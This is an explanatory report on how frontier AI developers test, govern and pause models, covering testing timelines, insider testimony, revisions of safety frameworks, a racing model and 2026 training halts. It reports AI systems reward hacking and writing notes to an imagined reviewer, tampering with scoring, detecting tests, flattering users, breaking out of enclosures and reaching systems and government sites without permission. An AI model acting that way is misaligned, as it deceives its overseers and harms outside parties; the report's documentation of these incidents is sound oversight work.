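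GPT-6 Astra followed in September, and OpenAI rated it at the top level of its cybersecurity risk scale. In *GPT-6 Astra*, OpenAI said the model would go first to a limited set of organisations and "over the coming days" to all paying ChatGPT users. OpenAI says it tested the model with the tricks that had defeated earlier models' restrictions and with new automated attacks, and that it could apply stricter limits to users it considered high-risk.

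The main objections came from outside OpenAI. *GPT-6 Astra The System Card Alignment and What Comes Next* accepts most of the company's principal claims but finds others unjustified, including the claim that Astra cannot hide messages in ordinary-looking text. It also suggests that some of the behaviour OpenAI presents as better aligned may be a warning sign.

### Testing times

*Pre-Deployment Safety Testing Timelines for Frontier AI Models*, by the newsletter writer miclchen, collects dates given by several developers and outside testers. EA Crux Project's *Lab Behavior & Industry* attributes the six-month figure for GPT-4 to OpenAI's own documentation. METR, a non-profit that tests models for dangerous abilities, gives the date it got access to GPT-5.

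| Model | Time | What the time covers | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 (March 2023) | Six months or more | Testing as a whole | Confirmed by OpenAI, according to EA Crux Project |
| GPT-4o (May 2024) | One week | Tests for catastrophic risk | Confirmed by an OpenAI representative |
| GPT-4o (May 2024) | Several months | Outside red-teaming of various versions | OpenAI's statement |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet (February 2025) | About one week | Most of METR's work | Confirmed by METR |
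| o3 (April 2025) | Days, for some less than a week | Some testers' access | Unnamed sources |
| GPT-5 (August 2025) | Four weeks | METR's access before release | Confirmed by METR |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 (September 2025) | Seven days at most | AISI's access before release | Confirmed by published dates |
| GPT-5.1-Codex-Max (November 2025) | Two weeks | METR's evaluation | Confirmed by METR |
| GPT-5.5 (April 2026) | Eight days | Biology tests by SecureBio, an outside group | Confirmed by OpenAI |

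No comparable figure seems to be public for Bing, Bard, Grok's image editing or GPT-6 Astra.

Comparing six months for GPT-4 with a few days for o3 exaggerates the decline, because the first figure covers everything OpenAI did with the model and the second covers only the access that some testers had. The outside tests from 2025 and 2026 are easier to compare. They lasted between about one and four weeks, with no steady decline. Access of about a week was common at both Anthropic and OpenAI, so the unnamed sources' claim about o3 is believable. Even six months did not guarantee an orderly release, since GPT-4 reached Indian users of Bing before the safety board had evaluated it.

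### Resignations and the open letter of 2024

Jan Leike resigned from OpenAI days after it launched GPT-4o. He wrote that "safety culture and processes have taken a backseat to shiny products". He had led the Superalignment team, which by most accounts never received the computing power OpenAI had promised it, and he had disagreed with the company's leaders over safety, according to Windows Central's *OpenAI is reportedly prioritizing shiny products over safety processes again*. Later that month he joined Anthropic, a competitor.

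William Saunders, a research engineer who left OpenAI in February 2024, said he had noticed a pattern of "rushed and not very solid" safety work done to meet a shipping date. His account agrees with what the three unnamed people said about GPT-4o, which launched after he left.

In June 2024, several current and former OpenAI employees signed an open letter on a right to warn. They asked AI companies to release staff from confidentiality agreements so that staff could tell regulators and the public about risks. The letter is weak evidence about any particular launch. It is mainly useful as a reason not to infer much from employees' silence, because those who feel bound by such agreements may not report problems they have seen.

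### Sworn evidence in Musk v. OpenAI

Musk, who helped to found OpenAI, sued it in 2024, alleging that it had betrayed its non-profit mission. Former insiders testified under oath at the trial in April and May 2026. Mira Murati, OpenAI's former chief technology officer, gave the most specific evidence about testing. She said that Sam Altman had once wrongly told her that the company's lawyers had cleared a new model to bypass the internal safety board. According to *OpenAI's Former CTO Is Admitting Some Very Interesting Stuff About Sam Altman* (Dupré, 2026), she answered "no" when asked whether he had been telling the truth.

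Musk's lawyer contended that Altman had released a model called GPT-4 Turbo without a safety review, which may be the same incident. David Schizer, an expert on non-profit governance, testified that a board should not tolerate such conduct even if the model turned out to be safe. But Piedmont Exedra reports that Schizer, who was paid $1,500 an hour, was giving an opinion on facts the lawyer had asked him to assume, so his testimony does not help establish whether anyone skipped a review.

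Two former OpenAI board members described broader problems with what the board was told. Natasha McCauley said the board had "real doubts that we could trust what the CEO was telling us". Shivon Zilis said the board had "voiced extreme concern" about the release of ChatGPT "without any semblance of board communication", according to Khaleej Times' *In OpenAI trial, former technology chief says Altman sowed 'chaos,' distrust* (2026). Altman told the court that he was "an honest and trustworthy businessperson". He also argued that OpenAI had to adopt a for-profit structure to raise enough money to develop safe and powerful AI, according to Axios' *Altman and Musk put AI trust on trial* (2026).

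On 18 May the jury took two hours to find that Musk had sued too late, and the judge agreed and dismissed his claims. Goldman (2026) explains in *Jury rules against Elon Musk in $150 billion lawsuit against OpenAI* that they did not decide whether OpenAI had broken its commitments. Musk said he would appeal, according to KTVU's *Live updates* (2026).

Several of those who criticised OpenAI had competing interests. Murati now runs an AI company. Zilis works for Musk's company Neuralink and is the mother of four of his children. OpenAI argued that Musk was suing to help his company xAI, as OPB's *Jury sides with OpenAI in court battle with Elon Musk* (2026) reports. Musk testified that a company seeking profit could not be safe, then acknowledged that xAI seeks profit. Asked about OpenAI's "safety card", an informal name for the document that describes a model's tests, he replied, "Why would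 it be a card?" Axios' *Musk casts himself as AI's good guy in testimony vs. OpenAI* (2026) notes that xAI publishes equivalent documents.

### Coxon's departure from Anthropic

Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic in September 2026, after three years training models at OpenAI and then Anthropic. Harici's *Researcher quits Anthropic and warns AI firms gamble with lives* (2026) reproduces a post in which he wrote, "Neither company is acting responsibly." He had been at Anthropic for four months and left two months before he would have received his first shares. He told Axios' *Scoop* (2026) that he no longer had anything to gain from raising Anthropic's value.

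Coxon's sincerity is easier to believe because he gave up those shares, though he still holds shares in OpenAI. He might gain from damage to Anthropic, but he attacked both companies, so this motive seems unlikely. He also said that he had not seen Anthropic compromise safety to keep up with competitors, but he feared that it would have to cut corners later if the race continued. His resignation is therefore good evidence that an insider found the race alarming, but it is not evidence that Anthropic rushed a launch.

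Other departures are harder to interpret. Mrinank Sharma, who led safeguards research at Anthropic, resigned in February 2026 with a letter that described a world in peril from AI and "a whole series of interconnected crises". NE Herald's *'World in peril'* (2026) reports that many commentators suggested compromises on safety had prompted his resignation, but the words quoted here don't refer to any decision by Anthropic.

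### Bias among those who leave and those who stay

People who leave a company and speak out are not typical of its staff. Someone who thinks the testing was adequate has no reason to resign over it, and journalists seldom write about satisfied employees. Some leavers have lost an argument or a job, and others have joined or started competing firms. They may also know less than they seem to. A former OpenAI employee told the newsletter Obsolete that safety procedures were so "siloed" that he or she could never tell what the company had promised or whether it had kept those promises. Such an employee might not notice a skipped test, but might also assume a test was skipped when another team had done it.

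Employees who stay at AI companies have reasons to keep quiet or sound reassuring. Confidentiality agreements may bind them, and they could lose their jobs for criticizing the company. Many also own shares that would lose value if customers or regulators stopped trusting it. Axios observes that earlier researchers who resigned over safety did so after years of work, presumably once they had secured their shares. If so, the public hears some warnings later than it could have.

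The most credible statements are those that go against the speaker's interests. OpenAI's representative admitted that testing had been squeezed. Campbell, a witness called by Musk's side, conceded that in her "speculative opinion" OpenAI's approach to safety was better than xAI's. Murati said she had wanted Altman to remain chief executive. Coxon cleared Anthropic of something his readers might have assumed. After Coxon left, Anthropic's alignment lead, who stayed, admitted that the company had no clear solution for aligning superintelligent AI with human values, according to an AI-generated summary in OECD's *Anthropic Researcher Resigns, Warns of Existential AI Risks* (2026). Together, these statements support the fairly modest criticism that deadlines squeezed some tests and companies were unprepared for dangers they expected. The speakers do not describe a launch that went ahead after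 a test had found a catastrophic danger.

### The case for early and gradual release

The companies argue in their defence that users find faults that laboratories miss. OpenAI releases models in steps, an approach it calls iterative deployment. It writes that "no fixed evaluation suite can anticipate every behavior", so developers must combine testing with close monitoring, safeguards that can intervene, and the ability to pause a model or return to an earlier one. The Decoder's *Safety assessments show that OpenAI's o3 is probably the company's riskiest AI* reports that METR, which sells no models, has also said that testing a model's abilities before release is not enough by itself to manage risk.

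Testing before a launch can miss rare faults that users meet on the first day. Suppose a fault appears once in 100,000 conversations. If 100 testers hold 200 conversations each, they have only about an 18 per cent chance of seeing it. If a million people then have one conversation a day with the model, the fault will appear about ten times on the first day.

OpenAI also has the real example of a model that worked on its own for long periods and behaved in unwanted ways. The company used those failures to build new tests and better monitoring before it restored limited access. But this example supports a small, closely watched release better than a rapid public one. Astra was due to go from selected organisations to all paying ChatGPT users within days, which left little time to learn from the first group.

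The second part of the defence, that automated testing is faster, is also plausible. A program can put thousands of questions to a model overnight, so a week in 2025 might cover more than a month did in 2023. Automation works best for dangers that testers already know how to measure. It helps less with specialised training, or with experiments in which people attempt a difficult task with the model's help. Models may also detect that they are being tested. Coxon told Axios that this was now "just a daily fact of working with these AIs". If a model behaves well because it detects a test, more time or automation may not expose the problem.

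The two arguments also limit each other. The fewer problems laboratory tests can find, the less reassuring it is that a model passed them in a week, and the more the company depends on noticing problems after release.

An update to GPT-4o in April 2025 shows both the strength and the weakness of relying on users to find faults. The update made ChatGPT sycophantic: it flattered people and agreed with them too readily. OpenAI says its laboratory tests had generally looked good. Wider use exposed the fault, and OpenAI withdrew the update within days, much as the defence predicts. But the company had first tried the update on a small number of users, who seemed to like it. Its staff had already discussed the risk of sycophancy in GPT-4o, and OpenAI thinks that training on users' feedback probably made the fault worse. Users are much less likely to report a harm they enjoy than an answer that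 annoys them.

An experiment could help to settle how much companies would gain by testing models for longer before release. After releasing a model, a company could give outside testers the same version for another three months without telling them which faults users had found. The case for early release would be much stronger if the testers missed most of the serious faults. If they found most of them, the company could have caught those problems itself before customers did. Researchers could check the claim about automation by planting known faults in a model and comparing how many the automated and human testers find.

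Companies could also publish a log of serious faults found after release, listing the date of each fault, the time taken to repair it, and whether the harm was reversible. A company that releases gradually to learn should be able to point to stages it stopped or reversed because of what it saw. No frontier developer seems to publish a complete log of this kind. Such a log would still miss harms that take years to appear, because the company would probably have replaced the model several times by then.

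## Written safety commitments compared with conduct

Accounts of a launch show what a company did under pressure, but seldom what it had promised to do. Some of those promises appear in safety frameworks, which are companies' published rules on which dangerous capabilities they test for and what they do when a model has them. Anthropic and OpenAI have both rewritten theirs so that they can relax their own requirements in response to a rival's conduct. Both companies explained the changes openly, and competition is a better explanation for them than a loss of concern.

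### How to test a promise

A promise is testable if it names an event and what the company will do if that event happens. Suppose Larkfield, the invented company from earlier sections, writes that it will delay any launch if its agent deletes records in more than one test in 1,000. An outsider who sees the test results and the launch date can tell whether Larkfield kept its word. If Larkfield writes only that it takes record-keeping seriously, an outsider can't check whether it did.

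If the agent's failure rate never reaches the limit, the promise remains untested. A month before the test, Larkfield could also change the limit to one in 100. It would not have broken its promise, but the promise would no longer protect anybody, so one has to compare successive versions of a framework as well as examine the company's conduct.

Most frameworks cover only some long-run consequences. Anthropic (2023) limited its first policy to large-scale devastation that a model causes directly, such as thousands of deaths, and left out harm from broader social processes, which it called important. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) sets a similar threshold and tracks only harms that would be immediate or impossible to remedy. OpenAI also removed persuasion from the framework in the 2025 revision, saying that many of its risks needed society-wide solutions. Fortune (2025) described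 this as a move from mandatory testing for disinformation to voluntary consideration. A company could therefore comply with its framework while its products gradually damaged public debate.

### Joint promises and their scorecards

In July 2023 seven companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta, made eight voluntary commitments to the White House, and nine more companies joined later. The companies promised, for example, to have people inside and outside the company test models before release, and to protect unreleased model weights from theft. Most of the commitments didn't include a specific event that would trigger them.

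*Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) scored all 16 companies on what they had publicly disclosed. OpenAI scored highest, at 83 per cent, and the average was a little over half. The average for protecting model weights was only 17 per cent, and 11 companies scored zero. Those 11 had published nothing that earned a point, but they may still have protected their weights. The study is therefore stronger evidence that companies withheld information than that they broke their commitments.

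The companies that signed the Seoul commitments in May 2024 promised to publish safety frameworks before a summit in Paris in February 2025. They also promised not to develop or deploy a model if they could not keep its risks below the limits they had set. Twenty companies eventually signed, and METR counted twelve with published frameworks in early 2025, including Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and Microsoft. Mistral and Zhipu were among those that missed the deadline. xAI published only a draft, promised a revised version within three months, and missed that date too.

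The Future of Life Institute's AI Safety Index grades companies on a wider range of practices. In the December 2025 edition, its reviewers gave Anthropic and OpenAI a C+ and Google DeepMind a C, while Meta, xAI and three Chinese companies got grades in the D range. No company, even those with the highest overall grades, got more than a D for existential safety, which includes having a credible plan to control very capable AI. The grades depend on the reviewers' judgment, and the institute campaigns for tighter limits on AI.

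On 29 September 2026 President Trump and the heads of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The Associated Press described the accord as voluntary in *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development*. The accord covers internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee. Trump called it "morally binding", but nobody can enforce it in court. Outsiders will be able to check whether each company appoints an auditor, but it will be harder for them to tell whether an auditor's objection ever stops a launch.

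### Anthropic's pledge to pause

Anthropic made a much more specific promise in September 2023. Version 1.0 of its Responsible Scaling Policy sorted models into AI safety levels, loosely based on the biosafety levels for laboratories that handle dangerous organisms. Anthropic's model at the time, Claude 2, was at level 2. A level 3 model would substantially increase the risk of catastrophic misuse, or show early signs of being able to copy itself and operate without people. Anthropic promised to pause training or delay release whenever it could build a more capable model but could not make it safe under these rules.

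Under the policy, Anthropic would test a model each time its effective computing power (computing power adjusted for better training methods) grew fourfold, and also every three months. It intended the tests to give warning while the model was still a factor of six below the danger point. If a test gave a warning before the safeguards were ready, Anthropic would stop training and investigate. If the model had already passed the next level, it would lock down the weights and consider deleting them. Anthropic also said it would manage its finances so that it could afford a pause. Its *Responsible Capability Scaling* called the commitment to pause "perhaps the most notable aspect" of the policy.

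In a footnote to the 2023 policy, Anthropic also anticipated the argument about rivals, writing that a catastrophic risk from other companies' models did not make it acceptable for its own to pose one. The one exception was for an emergency, such as a rogue state developing AI so recklessly that it would probably cause an imminent global catastrophe. Anthropic might then loosen its rules substantially, but only after consulting governments.

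Anthropic's conduct in the first year was close to what it had promised. According to its log of changes to the policy (Anthropic, 2026), it admitted several lapses in October 2024. It had finished one round of tests three days late. Some tests had not used basic techniques for bringing out a model's abilities, and those in one area had not been designed to give the sixfold margin. Anthropic judged that the lapses had posed minimal risk. They do look minor, and few companies publish such a list. But Anthropic then partly resolved the problem by changing the rules, extending the interval between tests to six months and dropping the fixed margin.

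Anthropic made two more changes shortly before it activated its level 3 safeguards in May 2025. It had originally promised to define its tests for level 4 before training a level 3 model beyond the warning point. It dropped this promise in March, on the grounds that dangerous capabilities do not naturally come in discrete levels. On 14 May it stopped requiring level 3 security to withstand sophisticated insiders, saying that the dangers at this level did not justify such protection.

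Both reasons are plausible, but the timing shows how a company can ease a rule as the rule comes closer to applying. But Anthropic activated the safeguards as a precaution, before it was certain that its model needed them. They included programs that block requests for help with chemical and biological weapons. In this case, a written promise probably did change a product.

### Version 3.0

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (May 2025) still opened by describing the policy as a public commitment not to train or deploy dangerous models without adequate safeguards. Nine months later, Anthropic replaced it with version 3.0 (2026), which separated the company's own plans from its recommendations for the whole industry. Anthropic wrote that it could not commit to following those recommendations unilaterally. It still promised to delay, but only in certain situations.

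| Situation | What Anthropic promises |
|---|---|
| It has, or will soon have, a "highly capable" model, and clearly no competitor is close | To delay as needed until it can make a strong case that it has contained catastrophic risk, but only while it believes it has a significant lead |
| All competitors with such models can make a strong case for safety | To match or exceed their precautions, and to delay until it can |
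| A competitor has a much better safeguard that Anthropic could adopt at similar cost | To make a significant effort to match it, but not necessarily to delay |
| The race is close and at least one competitor is careless | No promise to delay |

The policy covers the cases in the first three rows but not the one in the last, which may well be the most common in a competitive industry. The promises in the first two rows also apply only to models powerful enough to compress two years of AI progress, at the pace of 2018 to 2024, into one year.

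In its announcement of version 3.0, Anthropic (2026) gave three reasons for the change. First, its tests had often failed to show whether a model had crossed a threshold. For example, its models passed most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so it could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low, but the tests did not establish that the risk was high. Second, the political climate had turned against regulation. Third, one company might be unable to provide some of the safeguards for the higher levels. The research organisation RAND had written that security against the most capable state attackers was "currently not possible" and would probably need help from national security agencies.

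Anthropic also argued in the policy itself that if a careful company stopped while others continued, the companies with the weakest protections would set the pace, and the careful one would lose its ability to do safety research. Anthropic conceded that this had not yet happened, but thought it likely enough to prepare for.

The headlines were critical, including Semafor's "Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development" and Transformer's "The end of voluntary pauses". But the best reply to Anthropic's argument is its own 2023 footnote. Competition was already a familiar problem then, and Anthropic had promised not to use other companies' models as an excuse. Its emergency exception required the threat of imminent global catastrophe, whereas under version 3.0 a close race is enough.

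The timing also gives reason for suspicion, because Anthropic rewrote the policy just as its models were approaching one of the higher thresholds. Two weeks earlier, it had reported that Claude Opus 4.6 did not cross its threshold for automating AI research, but that this was becoming increasingly difficult to rule out with confidence. Anthropic itself wrote that it wanted to restructure the policy before it reached the higher levels. It could have kept the pledge in name by defining the higher safeguards loosely enough to meet easily, but it said this would have undermined the spirit of the policy.

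Version 3.0 was also stricter in some ways. Anthropic promised to publish a report on its models' risks every three to six months, with outside review in some cases. If Anthropic relies heavily on the argument that rivals are just as dangerous, its board and its Long-Term Benefit Trust (a body meant to hold the company to its mission) must approve the report. It must also explain how its safeguards compare with its competitors' and what it has done to encourage regulation. However, these are duties to explain, and Anthropic can fulfil them all without delaying anything.

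Readers of version 3.0 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* pointed out that its wording on pauses was unclear. Anthropic responded in April 2026 that it remained free to pause in other cases. In version 3.4 (July 2026), it wrote that it would "strongly consider pausing" in situations the table does not cover. Outsiders cannot test this promise, because Anthropic could consider a pause and still decide against it.

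### OpenAI's clause about rivals

OpenAI's April 2025 framework made provision for careless rivals ten months before Anthropic did. It sets two thresholds, "High" and "Critical", for biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks and AI that improves itself. A model at the High level needs adequate safeguards before release. A model at the Critical level also needs them during development, and OpenAI promised to "halt further development" until it had specified those safeguards.

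If another developer releases a High or Critical system without comparable safeguards, the new clause lets OpenAI lower its own requirements for that type of risk. OpenAI must first rigorously confirm that this has happened. It must also judge that the change would not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm, announce the change publicly, and keep its safeguards stronger than the other developer's.

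OpenAI's reason for the clause was that a dangerous release by another developer would raise the risk to everyone and limit how much OpenAI's own safeguards could achieve. This can be true, since blocking ChatGPT from explaining how to make a certain poison protects few people if anyone can download a model that explains it. OpenAI also noted that more laboratories were producing frontier models, and its *Updating our Preparedness Framework* presented the clause as a response to "shifts in the frontier landscape".

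Fortune reported that critics singled out this clause. Its main weakness is that the least careful company sets the minimum for OpenAI's safeguards. If safeguards could be scored out of 100, and OpenAI's scored 80 when a rival released a dangerous model with safeguards that scored 20, OpenAI could drop to 21 and still have stronger safeguards than the rival. The condition about overall risk should prevent such a large cut, but OpenAI would judge whether it had met that condition, and it would measure any added risk against a level that the rival's release had already raised.

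OpenAI's internal safety group also considers the baseline risk from other companies' models, among other factors, when it decides whether safeguards are sufficient for an ordinary release. OpenAI has to publicly announce any formal use of the new clause, but outsiders might not see how much weight the group gave to rivals in an ordinary decision.

OpenAI rated GPT-6 Astra Critical for cybersecurity in September 2026 and released it the same month. The release did not necessarily break OpenAI's promise to halt at that level, because the framework allows work on such a model to continue once OpenAI has specified adequate safeguards. Whether OpenAI kept the promise depends on when it first had reason to think Astra was at that level and whether the safeguards were ready by then.

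### Why developers who care may still cut safety

Both companies argue that competition limits what one careful developer can do. Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013), in *Racing to the Precipice*, built a simple mathematical model of this problem. Several teams race to build the first powerful AI, and each can go faster by taking fewer precautions. The model has four quantities:

- *n* is the number of teams.
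- *s* is the level of safety a team chooses, from 0 to 1. If that team wins, the chance of disaster is 1 − *s*.
- μ (mu) is the weight of capability. Each team's capability is a random number between 0 and μ, so a large μ means that skill matters more than cutting corners.
- *e* is enmity, from 0 to 1. A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0 and another team's success at 1 − *e*.

Each team's score is its capability minus its safety, and the highest score wins. In the simplest version, no team knows any team's capability, including its own. All *n* teams are then in the same position, so they choose the same safety level *s* and each wins with probability 1/*n*.

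Now suppose one team lowers its safety by a tiny amount, ε. Its chance of winning rises by about ε/μ. Winning instead of losing is worth *s* − *s*(1 − *e*), which equals *se*, because whoever wins avoids disaster with probability *s*. The team therefore gains ε*se*/μ. But it would have won anyway with probability 1/*n*, and in that case it has made disaster more likely by ε, which costs it ε/*n*. The teams stop cutting when the gain equals the cost:

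*se*/μ = 1/*n*, so *s* = μ/(*ne*).

If this comes to more than 1, the teams choose full safety, *s* = 1. This agrees with the result in the paper.

With μ = 1 and *e* = 1, two competing teams each choose a safety level of 0.5, and five competing teams each choose 0.2. Two teams cannot stay at 0.8 because each has an incentive to cut its safety. If one team cuts by 0.01, it gains about 0.01 × 0.8 = 0.008 and loses 0.5 × 0.01 = 0.005, so it benefits overall. The other team has the same incentive, and both continue down to 0.5. Each still has an even chance of winning, but the chance of disaster has risen to 50 per cent.

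When enmity (*e*) is 1, a team considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster, which hardly describes a developer who cares about the world. When enmity is a moderate 0.5, two teams choose full safety, but five teams choose a safety level of only 0.4, which means a 60 per cent chance of disaster. Each of the five would much rather see a rival succeed than have a disaster. So developers who care may still cut corners, even though all of them would be better off if they could agree on full safety.

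In another version of the model, every team knows every team's capability, and the leading team chooses a safety level equal to its lead divided by *e*, up to a maximum of 1. This resembles Anthropic's promise to delay only while it has a significant lead. With two teams, μ = 1 and *e* = 1, this knowledge raises the chance of disaster from 50 to about 67 per cent. Publishing detailed test results could therefore intensify a race, although Armstrong and colleagues note that secrecy can make it harder for teams to trust one another and reach an agreement.

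### Whether one careful company makes a difference

Armstrong and colleagues do not consider a one-sided promise, but its effect can be worked out from their assumptions. If one of two teams credibly commits to full safety, again with μ = 1, *e* = 1 and no knowledge of capabilities, the other team's best choice is a safety level of about 0.82. That team wins two thirds of the time, so it has more to lose by causing a disaster. The overall chance of disaster falls from 50 to about 12 per cent. The careful team wins less often than before but is still better off, because its wins never lead to disaster.

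The result is different if the rival ignores what others do. Suppose the rival always chooses a safety level of 0.2. If the first team chooses 0.5, the chance of disaster is about 73 per cent. If the first team chooses full safety, the rival nearly always wins, and the chance rises to about 78 per cent. Anthropic's case for giving up its pledge is therefore sound if its rivals will not respond to restraint, but weak if they will.

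The evidence is mixed on whether Anthropic's rivals would follow its example. Anthropic itself reports that OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted broadly similar frameworks within months of its own, and that some companies introduced similar filters against biological weapons. These rivals apparently did respond to its example, at least when doing so required little sacrifice. A pause would require far more sacrifice than a filter, and nobody knows whether a competitor would have followed one.

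Several of the model's assumptions drive its pessimistic results. It assumes that one winner takes everything and that only the winner can cause a disaster. In practice, several frontier developers release AI systems of similar ability within months of one another, and any of them could do damage. A small lead is therefore less valuable than in the model, but other developers could still cause a disaster even if the leader is careful. Real companies also compete repeatedly, so they can punish a rival that breaks an agreement. They cannot choose an exact level of safety, because they do not know how dangerous their systems are.

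The assumption that safety always slows a team down is also doubtful. A commenter in the online discussion *AI arms race* objected that a system needs some kinds of safety to work properly, and suggested adding a government regulator to the model. If a given amount of safety slowed a team only half as much, the teams would choose twice as much safety, up to the maximum, so the two teams at 0.5 would move to full safety. A regulator that enforced a high minimum would make every team safer without changing its chance of winning. Neither change would encourage precautions that only slow a company down and that no regulator requires, such as a voluntary pause.

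### Concern, candour or competition

The revisions are weak evidence that the companies became less concerned. Anthropic introduced level 3 safeguards while it still had its pledge, and kept them when it dropped the pledge. Version 3.0 also requires it to say when it thinks a model poses a significant risk in absolute terms, even if rivals' models are as dangerous. A company that had stopped caring could have kept the 2023 text and interpreted it loosely.

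Candour explains more of the retreat, because a promise that a company does not intend to keep is worse than none if employees, customers and legislators rely on it. But Anthropic benefited from its pledge, including through a better reputation, for almost two and a half years, and dropped it before it had to bear the full burden of keeping it. Candour about the retreat also doesn't replace the protection that the promise offered. The Seoul commitments, which Anthropic and OpenAI both signed, make no exception for cases where rivals are careless, and both companies' revisions are hard to reconcile with them.

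Competition is the most convincing explanation for the revisions, though not a complete excuse, because both companies made their rivals' behaviour a formal reason for requiring less of themselves. Their conduct showed that they would give up time and money for safety, but the revisions show that neither was willing to promise to fall behind for it, whatever its leaders feared.

Laws may now remove part of the problem. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the AI governance research centre GovAI, notes that the voluntary frameworks were a basis for legislation in California, New York and the European Union. OpenAI has published a separate document on how its practices fit the Californian and European rules. These laws require companies to publish frameworks for managing catastrophic risk, but mostly leave each company to decide what would make it stop.

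## Delays, withheld releases and halted training

The new laws mostly let companies decide what would make them stop, so the best guide to what would is what already has. Since 2019, developers have delayed a model, withheld it or halted training in at least a dozen publicly known cases. In 2026, OpenAI made its widest halts after its AI agents had reached systems they had no permission to use. That year, OpenAI and Anthropic also made several narrower decisions before any known damage. Nearly all of these decisions dealt with dangers that the companies expected within months.

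### Three cases from before 2025

In February 2019 OpenAI announced GPT-2, a language model that could continue almost any passage in a plausible style, but published only a small version. It said people might use the full model to produce false news, spam and messages impersonating others. It released larger versions in May and August, and the largest in November, when it said it had seen no strong evidence of misuse. Some researchers accused OpenAI of seeking publicity, and the model looks harmless by later standards. OpenAI had no product to sell, so waiting nine months probably lost it little money. Still, it acted before anyone had come to harm, and it described the decision partly as an experiment in how laboratories might handle stronger models later.

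OpenAI finished training GPT-4 in August 2022 and launched it in March 2023. It spent those seven months testing the model and training it both to refuse harmful requests and to answer more accurately, so much of the work improved the product. Midway through this period, it also launched ChatGPT, which was built on an older model. The delay is therefore weaker evidence of a sacrifice for safety than its length suggests.

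Anthropic may have given up more by delaying Claude. It says that it trained the first version in the spring of 2022 and chose to use it for safety research instead of releasing it. By the time Claude came out in March 2023, ChatGPT had made OpenAI famous. Anthropic said it worried that demonstrating a powerful model would speed up the whole field, which is a long-term consequence of a release rather than a fault in the product. But this is Anthropic's own account, and a company barely a year old might have struggled to serve millions of users anyway.

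### Precautions in early 2026

In February 2026 Anthropic discarded three days of training on a model called Mythos Preview. Anthropic's post *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (31 August 2026) explains that the model had shown signs of reward hacking, or earning a high score in training without doing the task. It had started to write notes to "the reviewer" on tasks that mentioned no reviewer. Anthropic went back to a copy saved before the behaviour appeared, changed the training tasks and resumed training.

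Anthropic took larger steps in April. Its staff were producing reinforcement-learning environments, the tasks on which a model practises and receives scores, faster than its systems could vet them, so it froze all changes to the environments for about a month and rebuilt its checks. It found problems in more than 10 per cent of the environments then in use. Also in April, it began moving about 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy, and its product teams stopped developing most new features. Each team had to meet strict criteria before returning to its old work, and most had done so by early summer. According to Gizmodo, Anthropic said around the same time that it would not release Mythos to the public, because of the model's hacking ability.

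Anthropic later tested what a model would do without such protections by training one on 80 environments that models had cheated in or could have cheated in. In simulations, this model tried to break out of its enclosure, attacked other companies' simulated systems and tampered with its own scoring. None of the public models that Anthropic tested in the same hacking simulations behaved as badly. This is decent evidence that faulty training tasks can produce dangerous behaviour. It is weaker evidence of how much harm the freeze prevented, because ordinary training contained a much smaller share of faulty tasks. Some faulty tasks also remained after the overhaul, partly because reviewers had dismissed correct warnings as false alarms.

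OpenAI's clearest precaution in this period was against a gradual social harm. In March, it indefinitely shelved a sexually explicit mode for ChatGPT. Newser's *OpenAI Drops Plan to Release Erotic Chatbot* (2026), citing the *Financial Times*, reports that the company wanted long-term research on how intimate conversations with AI affect users and society. Newser also calls the project another "side quest" that OpenAI had dropped, so the company may also have been cutting distractions.

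### The halts of July and August

In July, agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. OpenAI immediately stopped running its frontier models in research systems where they could execute code or use tools with internet access. It restored more limited access fairly quickly, then paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on the latest models it intended to release. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), which announced the pause on 18 August, describes "great cost and delays to frontier research".

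The largest planned training run stayed on hold for longer. According to OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026), the company restarted it on 28 August, after putting new safety and security requirements in place, and continued to hold back some smaller experiments. Fortune (2026) reported that work on customer products continued throughout. Experts told Fortune that investigating the break-in had probably used between $4 million and $15 million of computing power. That seems to be the only outside cost estimate in any of these cases, and it does not cover the pause itself.

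OpenAI also adopted a standing rule for small halts. When its monitoring flags a likely breach of a critical security boundary, staff have 30 minutes to show that the alarm is false. If they cannot, the company expects them to pause the activity.

On 7 August OpenAI slowed work on GPT-6 Astra, which had played no part in the July break-in, because early evidence suggested that its hacking ability might be at the critical level. The company's safety framework required it to have the right safeguards before proceeding. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) called this possibly the first time a frontier developer had committed to slowing one of its own models for this reason. OpenAI started releasing Astra in early September. It had given no clear release date before the slowdown, so outsiders cannot tell how long the release was delayed.

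Anthropic reported on 30 July that its models had gained unauthorised access to real systems in three incidents during outside tests. It paused hacking tests by outside groups on unreleased models, briefly paused its own, and shut down its riskier training environments for several weeks. Axios' *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* (2026) reports that the training pauses were meant to give the company time to set up live monitoring and strengthen the enclosures that models run in. By 31 August, most training had resumed, though some environments were still closed, and Anthropic had restarted the outside tests under rules that require sealed enclosures, explicit limits in every prompt and live monitoring.

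On 19 August, Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) reported Anthropic's position that its guardrails prevented the kind of behaviour that might require a pause like OpenAI's. Twelve days later, Anthropic disclosed that it had also paused some training for several weeks. The two statements are hard to reconcile unless Anthropic considered its own pause too limited to compare with OpenAI's.

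### From September to the end of November

On 20 September one of OpenAI's research agents got past its network restrictions and reached the public internet. OpenAI stopped that training run and later paused all other training, evaluation and tool use by its most capable models. Condon (2026), in *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites*, dates the wider pause to 25 September, hours after the company disclosed that other agents had exceeded their instructions on federal websites over the summer.

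IANS's *OpenAI pauses training, evaluation of top AI models* reports that OpenAI would restart only after verifying that it had closed the gap and attacking its own systems to look for other gaps. OpenAI also decided not to resume training the model involved in the incident.

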